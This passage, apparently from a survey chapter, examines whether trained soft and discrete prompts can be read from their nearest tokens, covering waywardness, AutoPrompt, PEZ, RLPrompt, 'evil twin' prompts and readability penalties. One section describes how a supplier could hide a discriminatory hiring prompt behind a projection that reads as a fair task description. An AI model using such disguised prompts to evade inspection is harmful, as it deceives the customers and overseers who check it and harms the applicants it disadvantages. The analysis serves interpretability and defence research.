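If a prompt took on some of the meaning of a sentence it was close to, it should do better near a true description of its task than near irrelevant text. Khashabi and colleagues tested this by writing true descriptions of all five tasks and training prompts to project to them. Compared with unconstrained prompts of the same length, these prompts lost 1.0% of their accuracy on SST-2, 0.9% on SST-5, 1.4% on AG News, 4.1% on Subj and 0.5% on TREC. The average loss was 1.6%, compared with about 1.5% for prompts trained to project to irrelevant text.

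This is the most important result in the paper. The other experiments show that a prompt can do its task despite its nearest words, but this one shows that having nearest words that correctly describe the task did not measurably help. A reader who finds a true description in a projection therefore has little more reason to trust it than if the projection were computer code.

The 4.1% loss on Subj accounts for much of the average loss for true descriptions. Without Subj, the average loss is about 1.0% for true descriptions and about 1.4% for irrelevant text, so true descriptions may have a small advantage. Among the irrelevant texts, instructions for other tasks lowered performance by 2.2% on average, but random sentences lowered it by only 0.6%. Perhaps an instruction for the wrong task still pulls the model slightly towards that task. The prompts aimed at instructions also matched their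 target text more closely on most datasets, which could explain part of the difference.

A bigger reservation is that GPT-2 wasn't trained to follow instructions, so a true description would have been of limited use to it even as ordinary text. Current models follow written instructions for film reviews or news topics very well. With these models, a prompt that exactly matches a true description already works before any training, whereas if it matches a contradictory instruction, training has to overcome that instruction. The comparison might come out differently on such a model, although the vectors would also be acting on a more powerful network.

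### Why there is so much room around each word

Projection maps every vector in a continuous space to one of a finite list of tokens, so each token stands for a whole region of the space. In the earlier example's two-word vocabulary, with "good" at $(1,0)$ and "film" at $(0,1)$, every vector whose first number is larger than its second is closer to "good". Both $(0.8,0.3)$ and $(5,-40)$ therefore project to "good", but we have no reason to expect a model to respond to them in the same way.

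Khashabi and colleagues prove that such regions always contain infinitely many vectors, provided that the projection uses a proper distance. Let $d'$ be the distance from a token's embedding to the nearest other token's embedding. By the triangle inequality, any vector less than $d'/2$ from the first embedding is more than $d'/2$ from every other, so it projects to the first token. These vectors form a ball of positive radius, which in a continuous space contains infinitely many points. The same holds at every position in a prompt of $L$ vectors, so infinitely many soft prompts project to any given text.

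Only the experiments show that a region contains prompts for different tasks, because the proof doesn't cover what those prompts do. If the model responded to every vector near "good" roughly as it responds to "good", projection would be a sensible way to read a prompt, however many vectors there were.

The proof and the experiments also use different measures of closeness. Khashabi and colleagues prove the result for distances that obey the triangle inequality, but they project their trained prompts by choosing the token with the largest dot product (the sum of the products of two vectors' matching entries). The dot product isn't a distance, and under it some tokens may have no region at all. With tokens at $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$, $(-2,-2)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$, no nonzero vector has its largest dot product with the last token, not even that token's own embedding. This matters little in practice, because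 the high overlap scores show that nearly all the words in the 62 texts could be reached.

Khashabi and colleagues point to depth to explain why the model's behaviour varies so much within a region. A soft prompt enters before the first layer, and each later layer can amplify a small difference in its input. They cite theoretical work on the expressive power of deep networks. The smaller losses in larger GPT-2 models fit this explanation, but those models also have wider embeddings, so the experiment does not isolate depth. Patel and colleagues' conjecture about the irregular space between tokens would also lead us to expect such variation.

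Stronger evidence comes from models that handle images. In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) trained 4,800 vectors, each standing for one of 40 visual concepts, in three systems: one that generates pictures from text (Stable Diffusion), one that finds objects in pictures, and one that classifies pictures. Each vector started at the embedding of an ordinary word, the anchor, and could move away from it by at most a chosen fraction of the distance to the closest other word.

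Performance stopped improving once the limit on distance from the anchor word reached one half. Khashabi and colleagues' proof guarantees that the anchor remains the nearest word within that radius. In one case, Stable Diffusion drew a vase from a trained vector whose nearest word was "cat". Related anchors also had no clear advantage over unrelated ones. The result was the same for true task descriptions, in a very different setting.

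Trabucco and colleagues also found where the change happened. They started a vector at "strawberry" and trained it to produce sombreros. When they used only the early layers of the network that encodes the text, Stable Diffusion drew strawberries. When they included later layers, it drew sombreros. The early layers therefore handled the vector much as its nearest word would suggest, and later layers changed its meaning, which is roughly what the explanation from depth predicts.

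Trabucco and colleagues then transferred vectors from one system to another with a linear map fitted to more than 40,000 shared words. Embeddings of ordinary words worked almost as well after the transfer, but the trained vectors lost much of their effect. They compare the trained vectors to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an input make a model misjudge it. Each trained vector stood for one object in a short phrase, so the parallel with whole instructions is loose.

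### What ordinary training finds

Khashabi and colleagues proved that many soft prompts have the same nearest words, and showed that some of these prompts do well on tasks unrelated to those words. They had to add a term to the loss to find such prompts, so their result doesn't show that ordinary prompt tuning, which has no such term, produces prompts whose nearest words form a clear but false description. A fluent sentence would hardly ever appear by chance, because there are so many possible strings.

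The words nearest to an ordinarily trained soft prompt are mostly noise. In 2023, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues reported in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature* that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language, and warned that comparing the two directly may mislead.

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) gives the example of a four-vector prompt trained to have the same effect on Google's Gemma 3 4B as the instruction "Be concise". The vectors closed 97% of the gap in KL divergence, but their nearest tokens were "London" and fragments of Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with a cosine similarity of about 0.09.

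A vector chosen at random would probably have a nearest token about as close as "London" was, with a cosine similarity of about 0.09. Gemma 3 4B has embeddings of 2,560 numbers and a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. The cosine similarity between two random directions in that space has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2560}$, or about 0.02. The largest of 262,000 independent draws should lie about 4.6 standard deviations above zero, which is about 0.09. This is only a rough guide, because real embeddings are not independent random directions.

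Other prompts have sensible nearest words because of where their training began. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) describes trained vectors that each switch on one behaviour, such as answering in French. The vector for French started as the average of the embeddings in a written instruction. Its nearest token is "French", with a cosine similarity of 0.44 to 0.52, well above chance. The researchers also trained a vector for combining two behaviours, starting it at zero and pushing it away from the others. Its nearest token had a similarity of 0.09 to 0.10, which they call close to random.

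A vector can move far from its starting word and still have that word as its nearest. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes training a new token that started at the word "thing". On two of three models, the token ended far from "thing", but "thing" was still its nearest word. Zhang and colleagues report that starting tokens also persist as the nearest words in longer soft prompts. The geometry explains this if unrelated words have cosine similarities below about 0.1. A vector can then turn more than 70 degrees from its starting word, to a similarity of 0.3, and still be closer to it than to any other word.

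The useful neighbours of a soft prompt are sometimes image patches rather than words. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* describes soft prompts for detecting objects with a model that takes images and text. When the researchers left the object's name out of the query, the trained vectors moved close to the model's representations of image patches that showed the object, but their nearest text tokens were still close to those at the start of training. Looking only at the nearest words would have missed what the vectors had learned.

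In *Is Continuous Prompt a Combination of Discrete Prompts?*, Ju, Zheng and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a soft prompt's effect remains when each vector is replaced by its nearest token. They trained prompts of three vectors for BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, using 100 examples per label. On SST-2, the trained prompts reached 78.4% accuracy and the nearest tokens 49.9%, no better than guessing. Accuracy on two other sets of reviews also fell to about 50%. On AG News, the nearest tokens scored 49.6%, compared with 86.5% for the vectors and 39.7% for a random baseline, so they kept a little of the benefit.

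Nobody had tampered with these prompts, so their nearest words were uninformative after ordinary training alone, although BERT is a small model and three vectors are very few. This suggests that when a prompt comes from a trustworthy source, the main danger of projection is that the reader learns nothing or mistakes the starting text for a finding. Kongsomjit and colleagues go a little further and describe such projections as often misleading.

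### Reading a vector as a mixture of words

If one word per vector is too little, several might be enough. Ju and colleagues propose that each vector is a weighted combination of token embeddings,

$$p\approx\sum_{v\in V} r_v\,E(v),$$

where the weight $r_v$ says how much of token $v$ the mixture contains. One vector might come out as mostly "drama" with some "bad" and a little "jokes". A combination can always match the vector at least as closely as the nearest single token does, since that token with a weight of 1 is itself a combination.

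BERT has 30,522 tokens but only 768 numbers in each embedding. As Ju and colleagues point out, this means that infinitely many weighted combinations of token embeddings will almost always reproduce a given vector exactly. This would be as true of random noise as of a trained prompt, so finding such a combination is not evidence of what the prompt means.

Their method therefore selects among the possible mixtures. It trains the weights to keep the mixture close to the vector and to favour tokens that make BERT's predictions similar, as measured by KL divergence, to those it makes with the soft prompt. They allow no negative weights, push most weights towards zero and consider only the 1,500 most frequent tokens in the task's dataset.

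Replacing the soft prompts with these mixtures gave an accuracy of 75.2% on SST-2, close to the original 78.4%, and 74.2% on AG News, compared with the original 86.5%. The mixtures preserved much more of the effect than the nearest tokens did, but they were hardly any closer to the original vectors. On SST-2, the average squared distance was 0.0025 for the mixtures and 0.0026 for the nearest tokens, yet accuracy differed by 25 percentage points, so here too closeness was a poor guide to behaviour.

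It is less certain whether the mixtures explain the prompts. The candidate tokens come from the task's own dataset, so a prompt trained on film reviews can only be described in words common in film reviews. Some relevant words would therefore appear in the description whatever the vectors contained.

Ju and colleagues also tested the method on prompts made of real words, where the right answer is known. It gave "What" a weight of 41% in one case and "things" 30%. It missed "exactly" but gave more than 20% to synonyms such as "completely". It gave "cat" only 1.3%, and the rest went to a jumble of other words. Ju and colleagues explain that "cat" does nothing for film reviews, so the part of the method that looks at predictions has no information to use. But that position contained only "cat". A method that recovers the words useful for the task and misses the others will make a prompt look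 more sensible than it is.

The result is also harder to read than a sentence. It is a list of word weights for each position, which nobody could type into a model as an instruction, and it doesn't show how the words relate to one another.

### How a harmful prompt could look harmless

Even if misleading prompts are rare, they matter to someone inspecting a prompt from an untrusted source, because the supplier can search for one. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants by their CVs. The prompt discriminates against a minority group, by design or by accident. To reassure customers, the company shows them the nearest tokens, which give a fair description of the task. The customers test the prompt on a few CVs, none from that group, and don't notice the discrimination.

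This is a thought experiment, since Khashabi and colleagues trained their prompts for ordinary classification tasks and built none of them to do harm. But their results suggest that the deception would be easy. The seller can choose any text, needs one extra term in the training loss and loses perhaps 2% in accuracy, so poor performance would not reveal the deception. Bailey and colleagues likewise warn that uninterpretable soft prompts could allow malicious manipulation.

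A projection could also be misleading without anyone intending to deceive. The tokens nearest to a soft prompt tend to stay the same during training, so a developer might start with the embeddings of "Rank these applicants on merit", train on biased hiring decisions and end up with a biased prompt that still projects to the original sentence, which might mislead the developer too.

Customers could partly protect themselves by typing the projected text into the model and comparing its answers with those from the soft prompt. The difference would be obvious for the news classifier whose prompt projects to an instruction about combining facts. The test would work less well for the CVs, because a fair instruction and a biased prompt could rank most applicants similarly and differ only for the group the prompt disadvantages. Customers would find the bias only if they included CVs from that group,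 and then they could find it without the nearest tokens.

Waywardness also complicates attempts to train soft prompts to be readable. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a search for vectors that both perform the task well and project to fluent text may find ones that do the task but project to a fluent sentence about something else.

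## Are trained prompts made of real words any easier to read?

Projecting a soft prompt onto its nearest words is misleading because the two are different inputs. A prompt made of real tokens avoids this problem but is harder to train. AutoPrompt, PEZ and RLPrompt are methods for finding such prompts.

### AutoPrompt: swapping one token at a time

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) wanted to find out what BERT and its stronger relative RoBERTa had learned in their original training. Both models fill in blanks, so the input is a film review followed by a few trainable tokens and a blank for the verdict.

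AutoPrompt takes one trainable position $j$, with token $t_j$, and computes how the log-probability of the correct answer would change if the embedding there moved slightly. It uses this gradient to score every possible replacement $w$:

$$\text{score}(w)=E(w)^\top\,\nabla_{E(t_j)}\log p_\theta(y\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_L).$$

The score is a straight-line estimate that is reliable only for small changes, and replacing one word with another is a large change. AutoPrompt therefore uses the scores only to make a shortlist of 10 or 100 tokens. It then runs the model with each of them in place, keeps the best and repeats the process. Neighbouring tokens influence the choice only through their effect on the answer, so nothing in the search favours tokens that form a sentence.

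The best trained prompt for RoBERTa on SST-2, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for the hand-written prompt "this movie was". The trained prompt accounts for only part of the difference, because the program also chose which words in the blank would count as positive or negative. Allowing three words per label instead of one added about 10 points for RoBERTa. Shin and colleagues concede that their prompts are less interpretable than human-written ones.

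### PEZ: keeping a continuous copy

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, proposed PEZ, which keeps a soft prompt in the background but never runs the model on it. In each round, PEZ finds the token $t$ nearest to each vector $p$, runs the model on those tokens, and computes the gradient $g$ of the loss at their embeddings. It then applies that gradient to the continuous vector, with a step size $\eta$:

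$$t=f_U(p),\qquad g=\nabla_{E(t)}\,\ell\big(E(t)\big),\qquad p\leftarrow p-\eta\,g .$$

After the last round, the nearest tokens become the prompt.

Take the two-word vocabulary again, with "good" at $(1,0)$ and "film" at $(0,1)$, and suppose the continuous vector is $(0.8,0.3)$ and the step size is 0.1. The nearest token is "good", so PEZ runs the model with "good". Suppose the gradient there is $(1,-2)$, which means that lowering the first number or raising the second would reduce the loss. PEZ subtracts $(0.1,-0.2)$ from the continuous vector, giving $(0.7,0.5)$. This is still closest to "good", so the prompt does not change. If the next batch of examples gives the same gradient, the vector moves to $(0.6,0.7)$ and the word changes to "film".

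A simpler method would project the vector itself after every step. The vector would start from "good" at $(1,0)$, move to $(0.9,0.2)$, return to $(1,0)$ and never get further. The continuous copy lets small gradients add up until they change a word.

PEZ runs the model only on real tokens, so the final projection loses nothing, but restricting the prompt to them lowers accuracy. With GPT-2 Large, Wen and colleagues got 88.1% on SST-2 and 77.1% on AG News from ten-token prompts, compared with 93.4% and 92.8% from soft prompts. With no trained prompt and only a short fixed phrase before the answer, the model scored 80.8% and 58.3%. PEZ achieved a little over half of the soft prompts' improvement on each task. Researchers still use it as a baseline, as in *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026).

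### RLPrompt: rewarding a prompt generator

In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to generate prompts one token at a time, without using gradients from the prompted model. This network was a small frozen language model with 3.1 million trainable parameters added near its output. A program tested the prompts on labelled examples, and reinforcement learning adjusted the added parameters to favour prompts with high rewards. After training, they kept the best prompts and discarded the network.

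The reward depends on the gap between the probability of the correct label and that of the most likely wrong one. If the correct label has a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.3, the gap is 0.4, which the program multiplies by 200 to give a reward of 80. If the probabilities are reversed, the gap is −0.4, which the program multiplies by 180 to give −72. Deng and colleagues didn't base the reward on the probability of the correct label alone, because the network might then settle on prompts that make the model give every input the same label.

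Prompts made of real tokens aren't always less accurate than soft prompts, at least when training data is scarce. With 16 training examples per label, RLPrompt's five-token prompts reached 92.5% on SST-2, compared with 73.8% for soft prompts and 75.0% for AutoPrompt. The 91.4% reported in the AutoPrompt paper came from the full training set. On AG News, soft prompts were slightly ahead of RLPrompt, at 82.6% to 80.2%.

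### What comes out

| Method | Task | Trained prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | SST-2 | atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally | 91% |
| PEZ, with a slight readability penalty | SST-2 | negative vibeThis immatureollywood MandarinollywoodThis energetic screenplay | about 88% |
| RLPrompt | SST-2 | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly | 81% |
| RLPrompt | AG News | imentariesariesaryary | 80% |

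The accuracies come from different models and amounts of data, so we can't use them to rank the methods. None of the strings is an instruction, but some make more sense once we know where they go. Both "totally" and "profoundly" come right before the model's answer, where a word such as "great" or "terrible" fits naturally.

Deng and colleagues found many such words in their prompts for sentiment, including "Absolutely", "downright" and "Really". Prompts for news topics tended to contain "News", "Reports" or "Stories". "Absolutely" alone scored 91.7% on SST-2 with RoBERTa and 87.8% with GPT-2 Large. A person can see why it works, but only by reading it as the start of a sentence that the model has to finish, rather than as an instruction.

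This kind of reading explains little. Lengthening the prompt to "Absolutely VERY absolute VERY absolute" raised RoBERTa's accuracy slightly, to 92.7%, but cut GPT-2's to 73.8%, and a reader would have no reason to expect that from the words. "Imentariesariesaryary" is even harder to interpret.

### Readable prompts with unreadable twins

These searches selected strings for accuracy, so nobody knows which sentence, if any, has the same effect as each string. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts have evil twins*, instead started with a readable prompt and looked for a different string that would make the model respond the same way.

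They first had the model generate 100 responses, $d_1,\dots,d_n$, to the original prompt $q$. They then searched for the string $s$ that made those responses most probable. This amounts to minimising an estimate of the KL divergence between the two sets of possible responses:

$$\hat D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log p_\theta(d_i\mid q)-\log p_\theta(d_i\mid s)\big].$$

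The first term is the same for every $s$, so the search can omit it and use only the responses. Like AutoPrompt, the search uses gradients to shortlist new tokens and trial runs to choose among them. It worked best when it started from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt, based on the responses.

Melamed and colleagues tried this on 100 instructions with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", they found the string "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which had a KL divergence of 3.7 from the original. GPT-4's guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", had a divergence of 19.4. These figures are for whole responses, not single tokens. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 3.7 means that a typical response to the original is about 40 times less probable with the garbled string ($e^{3.7}\approx 40$). With GPT-4's guess, it is about 270 million times less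 probable.

The garbled string was closer to the original than GPT-4's guess in 92% of cases. The original prompt is itself English and has a divergence of zero by definition, so this result doesn't mean that gibberish works better than English. The search didn't always succeed, and for "I started eating healthier" the divergence was still about 24. In another case, the search kept GPT-4's readable paraphrase unchanged, with a divergence of 1.2.

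Many of the twins are also partly readable. "Aerate soil" survives intact in the example, and a person might guess the rest. If only such words affected the output, the twin would be a readable prompt with noise around it. To test this, Melamed and colleagues replaced individual tokens with a placeholder for unknown text. The replacements generally changed the model's output more in the twins than in the originals, so at least some of the strange tokens contribute to the effect.

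### Do the strings work on other models?

Melamed and colleagues gave the strings found with Vicuna-7B to 13 other models and had GPT-4 rate the responses on a three-point scale. Of 100 strings, 71 got the top rating with Vicuna-7B itself, 75 with Google's Gemini Pro, 62 with GPT-4 and 36 with Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Gemini Pro did slightly better than Vicuna-7B, perhaps because a capable model can work out the request from the surviving words, much as a person would. The ratings are also a looser test than KL divergence, since a response can answer the request without resembling what the model would have written for the original prompt.

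The evidence conflicts on whether strings transfer better to larger or smaller models. Deng and colleagues found that prompts trained on small models often worked as well or better on large ones, while prompts trained on large models did much worse on small ones. Melamed and colleagues found the opposite with Pythia, a family of models that differ only in size. Strings fitted to the smallest Pythia model had an average divergence of 13.3 on that model and 28.5 on one about 100 times larger. For strings fitted to the larger model, the averages were 19.7 on that model and 18.0 on the smallest.

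The results may conflict because the two groups measured different things. Deng and colleagues measured accuracy, and a larger model may classify reviews well with any reasonable cue. Melamed and colleagues measured faithfulness, by testing how closely each model's responses to the trained prompt matched its own responses to the original prompt.

### Do the strings mean anything to a model?

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, argue that models can find meaning in text that looks like noise to people. They shuffled the words of ordinary sentences and inserted exclamation marks, then swapped tokens to make two models more likely to translate the string back into the original sentence. A sentence about someone collecting starfish became a string containing "algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly. seastar collected".

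Duan and colleagues then gave the strings to five other models, including GPT-4o, and asked them ordinary questions about the content. Some questions were about invented facts, so the models could not answer from memory. Others were simple mathematics problems.

| Text before the question | Invented facts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 98% | 88% |
| Optimised string | 80% | 54% |
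| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |

The models recovered a lot from the optimised strings, and the search added about 26 percentage points to what they recovered from the shuffled words. The main reason for doubt is that the strings keep many tokens from the original sentences. When Duan and colleagues barred those tokens, performance was much worse. They also found that the original tokens usually affected the model more than the added ones. They explain that models filter out the noise and reassemble the keywords, which is more like reading a damaged sentence than knowing a secret language.

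How a model interprets a string also depends partly on the question that follows it. Duan and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of a string and of its original sentence became much more similar once the model had processed the relevant words of the question. They conclude that models don't always understand such a string on its own, and that in an unrelated context it might have a different effect from the sentence.

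A twin and its original also differ inside the model. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) report in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* that optimised prompts consist mainly of punctuation and relatively rare nouns, and that a small set of the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) is enough to distinguish them from natural prompts. According to George Washington University's *Intriguing properties of language models*, a page about the same group's research, chat models represent a twin and its original similarly in the early and late layers but differently in the middle ones. Two prompts can therefore lead to similar outputs through partly different internal processing, a possibility that Jacovi and Goldberg warn about.

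### Unreadable doesn't mean untranslatable

The trained prompt "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno" does roughly what a six-word English request does. A prompt that people cannot read may therefore still have an equivalent in natural language.

The same is true of some soft prompts, such as the four vectors that had nearly the same effect as "Be concise". Melamed and colleagues also trained a soft prompt on a model's responses to one readable prompt, and the KL divergence between the two prompts shrank as they added responses.

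However, every twin has a readable equivalent because the researchers started with a readable prompt. A prompt trained on thousands of labelled examples may not have one, since its effect may depend on patterns that no short sentence could describe.

An experiment by Deng and colleagues suggests that an unreadable trained prompt can have a readable equivalent even when training didn't start from one. They trained prompts that made GPT-2 XL rewrite negative reviews as positive ones and vice versa. The trained prompts, which included "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", averaged 61.4 on a combined score for content, style and fluency, compared with 53.4 for three hand-written prompts. But the best hand-written prompt, which introduced the text and then a more positive or negative rewrite, scored 62.3, almost as high as the best trained prompt's 62.8, although similar scores don't prove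 that the two prompts made the model behave the same way.

Finding an English equivalent for a prompt may be easier from its outputs than from its tokens. GPT-4 guessed from the outputs and usually got the topic right, but had more trouble with the details. For example, its question about aerating a garden left out the request for two ways, although the garbled string still contained the word "ways".

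## What happened when readability was added to the training goal?

AutoPrompt, PEZ and RLPrompt normally pick tokens only for their effect on the model's answers. Patel and colleagues added a penalty for prompts that had low probability under a language model, and measured how much task performance fell. They conclude that there is a "fundamental trade-off" between interpretability and performance.

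### Two aims in one formula

For training with gradients, Patel and colleagues propose minimising

$$J(P)=\ell(P)+\lambda\,\mathrm{PPL}(t_1,\dots,t_L),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the task, $t_1,\dots,t_L$ are the tokens nearest to the prompt's vectors, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much readability counts. A frozen copy of GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, computes the perplexity. Moving a vector slightly usually leaves its nearest token unchanged, so the perplexity term has no useful gradient at the vector itself. Their solution is the same shortcut that PEZ uses for the task loss.

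RLPrompt doesn't need gradients from the model it prompts, so the penalty can go straight into the reward:

$$R=\beta\,R_{\text{task}}-\alpha\,\mathrm{PPL}.$$

With $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=0$, this is ordinary RLPrompt. With $\beta=0$ and $\alpha=1$, the search ignores the task and looks only for predictable text.

Patel and colleagues trained soft prompts and PEZ prompts for T5-small (about 77 million parameters) on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions. They used RLPrompt with the similarly small DistilGPT2 (82 million) to classify film reviews in SST-2 and rewrite Yelp reviews. Only the RLPrompt experiments ended up including the penalty.

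### Film reviews

| Tokens | What the search rewarded | Accuracy | From a sample prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Task only | 81% | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| 5 | Task, with a penalty of weight 0.01 | 71% | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| 5 | Low perplexity only | 50% | Site Style Set Style : |
| 15 | Task only | 78% | Platform Offline Remote Student Station |
| 15 | Task, with a penalty of weight 0.01 | 69% | Site Site Site Manager Manager |
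| 15 | Low perplexity only | 50% | Options Info Info Info |

Guessing is right about 50% of the time. The five-token prompt beat that by 31 percentage points without the penalty and by 21 with it, and the 15-token prompt beat it by 28 and 19. At both lengths, the penalty removed about a third of the prompt's benefit.

The two prompts trained only for low perplexity are weak evidence of a trade-off between readability and task performance. Their training never used the labels, so they would probably have scored near chance however readable they were.

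The loss in accuracy also brought no obvious gain in readability. Perplexity fell and common English words became more frequent, but "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely" is no easier to understand than "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly". The experiment therefore showed a trade-off between accuracy and perplexity, but Patel and colleagues did not ask people whether they found the penalised prompts more readable.

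Only the last word of these prompts makes sense. "Absolutely" and "profoundly" both fit just before the model's verdict, whereas the prompt produced without regard to the task has no such word. Perhaps the final word accounts for most of each prompt's effect, which researchers could check by deleting the other four.

Patel and colleagues find it strange that so many of the words come from computing. The penalty can't be the whole cause, because the prompts trained without it already contain "Widget", "Offline" and "Browser". A more likely source is the network that writes the prompts. In Deng and colleagues' version of RLPrompt, this network is built on DistilGPT2 and starts every prompt from the placeholder word "classification". A model trained on web pages might well continue that word with words from menus and settings. If so, the computing words result from how the search starts and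 have nothing to do with film reviews. Training with a different placeholder would test this.

The prompts also changed from one epoch of training to the next, so the words a reader sees depend on when training stopped. If the text described what the search had learned about the task, later versions should have refined earlier ones, but they did not.

### Rewriting Yelp reviews

The Yelp task was to rewrite a review in a different style without losing its content. Two scores measured how well the rewrite kept the original's meaning and whether it had the intended style. Patel and colleagues added the perplexity penalty to these scores and tried several weights.

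Task performance fell less here, with the content score dropping by about 10% while perplexity fell sharply. Patel and colleagues regard this as their most successful attempt at a readable prompt, although only individual words became easier to make out, and the prompts had no consistent meaning as phrases. In their example, words such as "description" replaced unintelligible tokens such as "Ggrated".

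Even that example may overstate the improvement. Deng and colleagues explain that a special character resembling a G marks a space before a word in their models' vocabulary. "Ggrated" is therefore probably the English word "grated" with its space marker showing, though "grated" is an odd word to find in an instruction about reviews.

With a readability weight of 0.5, the search still learned the task. With a weight of 1, it optimized only for low perplexity and made no progress on style or content. The tradeoff between readability and task performance seems abrupt rather than gradual. A plausible reason is that the search stays with a predictable string once that string earns more reward than any improvement on the task could add.

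### How repetition beats good prose

Repeated words such as "Site Site Site Manager" result directly from how perplexity works. A token that has just occurred several times in a row is very likely to occur again, so repeating it keeps perplexity low. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* gives the example of a token repeated 20 times, after which both people and language models would predict 20 more.

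Suppose GPT2-XL gives "Options" a probability of 1 in 10,000 at the start of a prompt, and "Info" a probability of 1 in 1,000 after it. The second "Info" gets 0.1, and each one after that gets 0.9. For a prompt of 15 tokens, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(\frac{9.21+6.91+2.30+12\times 0.105}{15}\right)\approx 3.7 .$$

The first two words are very surprising, but the 12 predictable ones at the end bring the average surprise down. A sensible instruction in which each token had a probability of 1 in 50 would have a perplexity of 50, so "Info Info Info" would score much better in the search.

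The trick works less well for short prompts. A five-token prompt with the same probabilities has only two easily predicted words at the end, so its perplexity is about 41. This fits the samples, in which the 15-token prompts are much more repetitive than the five-token ones.

The same effect occurs in real text. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last token of each Wikipedia passage 12 times, the average perplexity fell from 412 to 35.

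Patel and colleagues used perplexity as a proxy for whether people can understand a text. In ordinary writing, low perplexity and readability usually go together, because people seldom write the same word 14 times in a row. But a search procedure selects the strings that score best, and some of those are strings no person would write. When it selects one of these, the reward rises without any gain in readability.

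Researchers who generate longer texts know this problem and use other measures alongside perplexity. *RangeSWA* (2026), a paper on a different kind of language model, also reports the variety of words in each text and the share of four-word sequences that are repeated. It flags results with very low variety and does not count them among the best. The repetition measure would easily catch the "Info" prompt. If "Info" fills every place after "Options" in the 15-word prompt, 11 of its 12 overlapping four-word sequences are identical.

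A penalty for repetition would close this loophole but might not make the prompts readable. For example, the prompt "Site Style Set Style :" repeats only one word and still contains nothing about film reviews.

### Did anything learn BoolQ?

For BoolQ, Patel and colleagues compared T5-small's scores for "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. Over five trials, the best soft prompts reached 62%, with either 20 or 100 vectors. PEZ reached 38%, the same as the model with no prompt. They concluded that PEZ had failed to converge and did not try it with the readability penalty, so they have no results for the objective $J$ they derived for it.

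The two accuracies add up to 100%, as we would expect if one prompt always produced "yes" and the other always produced "no". Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) report in *BoolQ* that 62.3% of the training questions have the answer "yes", and that always choosing "yes" would be right for 62.2% of the development set. Lester and colleagues give the same split for the validation questions, 62.2% to 37.8%. Rounded to whole numbers, these match the accuracies of the soft prompts and PEZ, which supports this suspicion.

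The simplest explanation is that T5-small already answered "no" to every question, PEZ left this unchanged, and the soft prompts switched every answer to "yes". The many copies of "yes" among the soft prompts' nearest tokens fit this explanation. It is still an inference, because a prompt that produced a mixture of answers could also score 62%. Counts of the "yes" and "no" answers would show whether it is correct, but Patel and colleagues report only the accuracy.

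If the explanation is right, neither method learned to answer the questions. Higher scores were possible, since Clark and colleagues got 69.6% with a fairly simple network trained only on BoolQ and 76.9% with a large version of BERT, while people reached 90%. The 24-point gap between the soft prompts and PEZ would also mean very little, because always answering "yes" takes no more understanding than always answering "no".

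This weakens another of Patel and colleagues' conclusions, that faithfulness also lowers performance. Changing the penalty in RLPrompt can't test that claim, because every RLPrompt prompt consists of real tokens and is perfectly faithful by their formulas. They compared faithful and unfaithful prompts only on BoolQ. The claim may still be true, and Wen and colleagues provide better evidence for it with GPT-2 Large, where soft prompts clearly beat PEZ.

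T5-small was also a difficult choice of model. Lester and colleagues explain that the original T5 models were trained to fill gaps in text, always beginning their output with a special marker. They suspected that a prompt alone could not easily override this pattern, so they first trained the models to continue ordinary text for up to 100,000 more steps. Without this step, some medium-sized T5 models never learned to produce a valid label on many tasks. Patel and colleagues do not say whether their copy of T5-small had the extra training. They guaranteed a valid answer by comparing only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", but both may have been very low.

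### Perplexities that look like logarithms

Patel and colleagues also report perplexities for the BoolQ prompts and for natural text of the same length. The numbers in brackets below, which are not theirs, show what each perplexity would be if the reported number were its natural logarithm.

| Prompt length | Natural text | Soft prompt, projected | PEZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 2.8 (17) | 6.1 (460) | 5.1 (170) |
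| 20 tokens | 2.5 (12) | 5.6 (280) | 6.5 (630) |
| 5 tokens | 2.6 (13) | 6.2 (480) | 8.1 (3,300) |

The reported numbers are far too low to be ordinary perplexities and may be logarithms. A perplexity of 6.1 would mean that a jumble of Romanian words and fragments was about as predictable to GPT2-XL as a choice among six equally likely tokens. Wang and colleagues got an average that low only after repeating the last ten tokens of each passage nine times. Deng and colleagues measured trained prompts for rewriting reviews with a GPT-2 model and found an average perplexity of about 254,000, or 82 when they forced the prompts to be fluent. The natural logarithms of those numbers, 12.4 and 4.4, are much closer to the range in the table.

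The numbers are therefore probably logarithms of perplexity, which measure the average surprise per token before exponentiation. Patel and colleagues do not say so, and this reading doesn't fit perfectly, because a perplexity of 13 is still low for five tokens of natural text, given how high Wang and colleagues' short passages scored.

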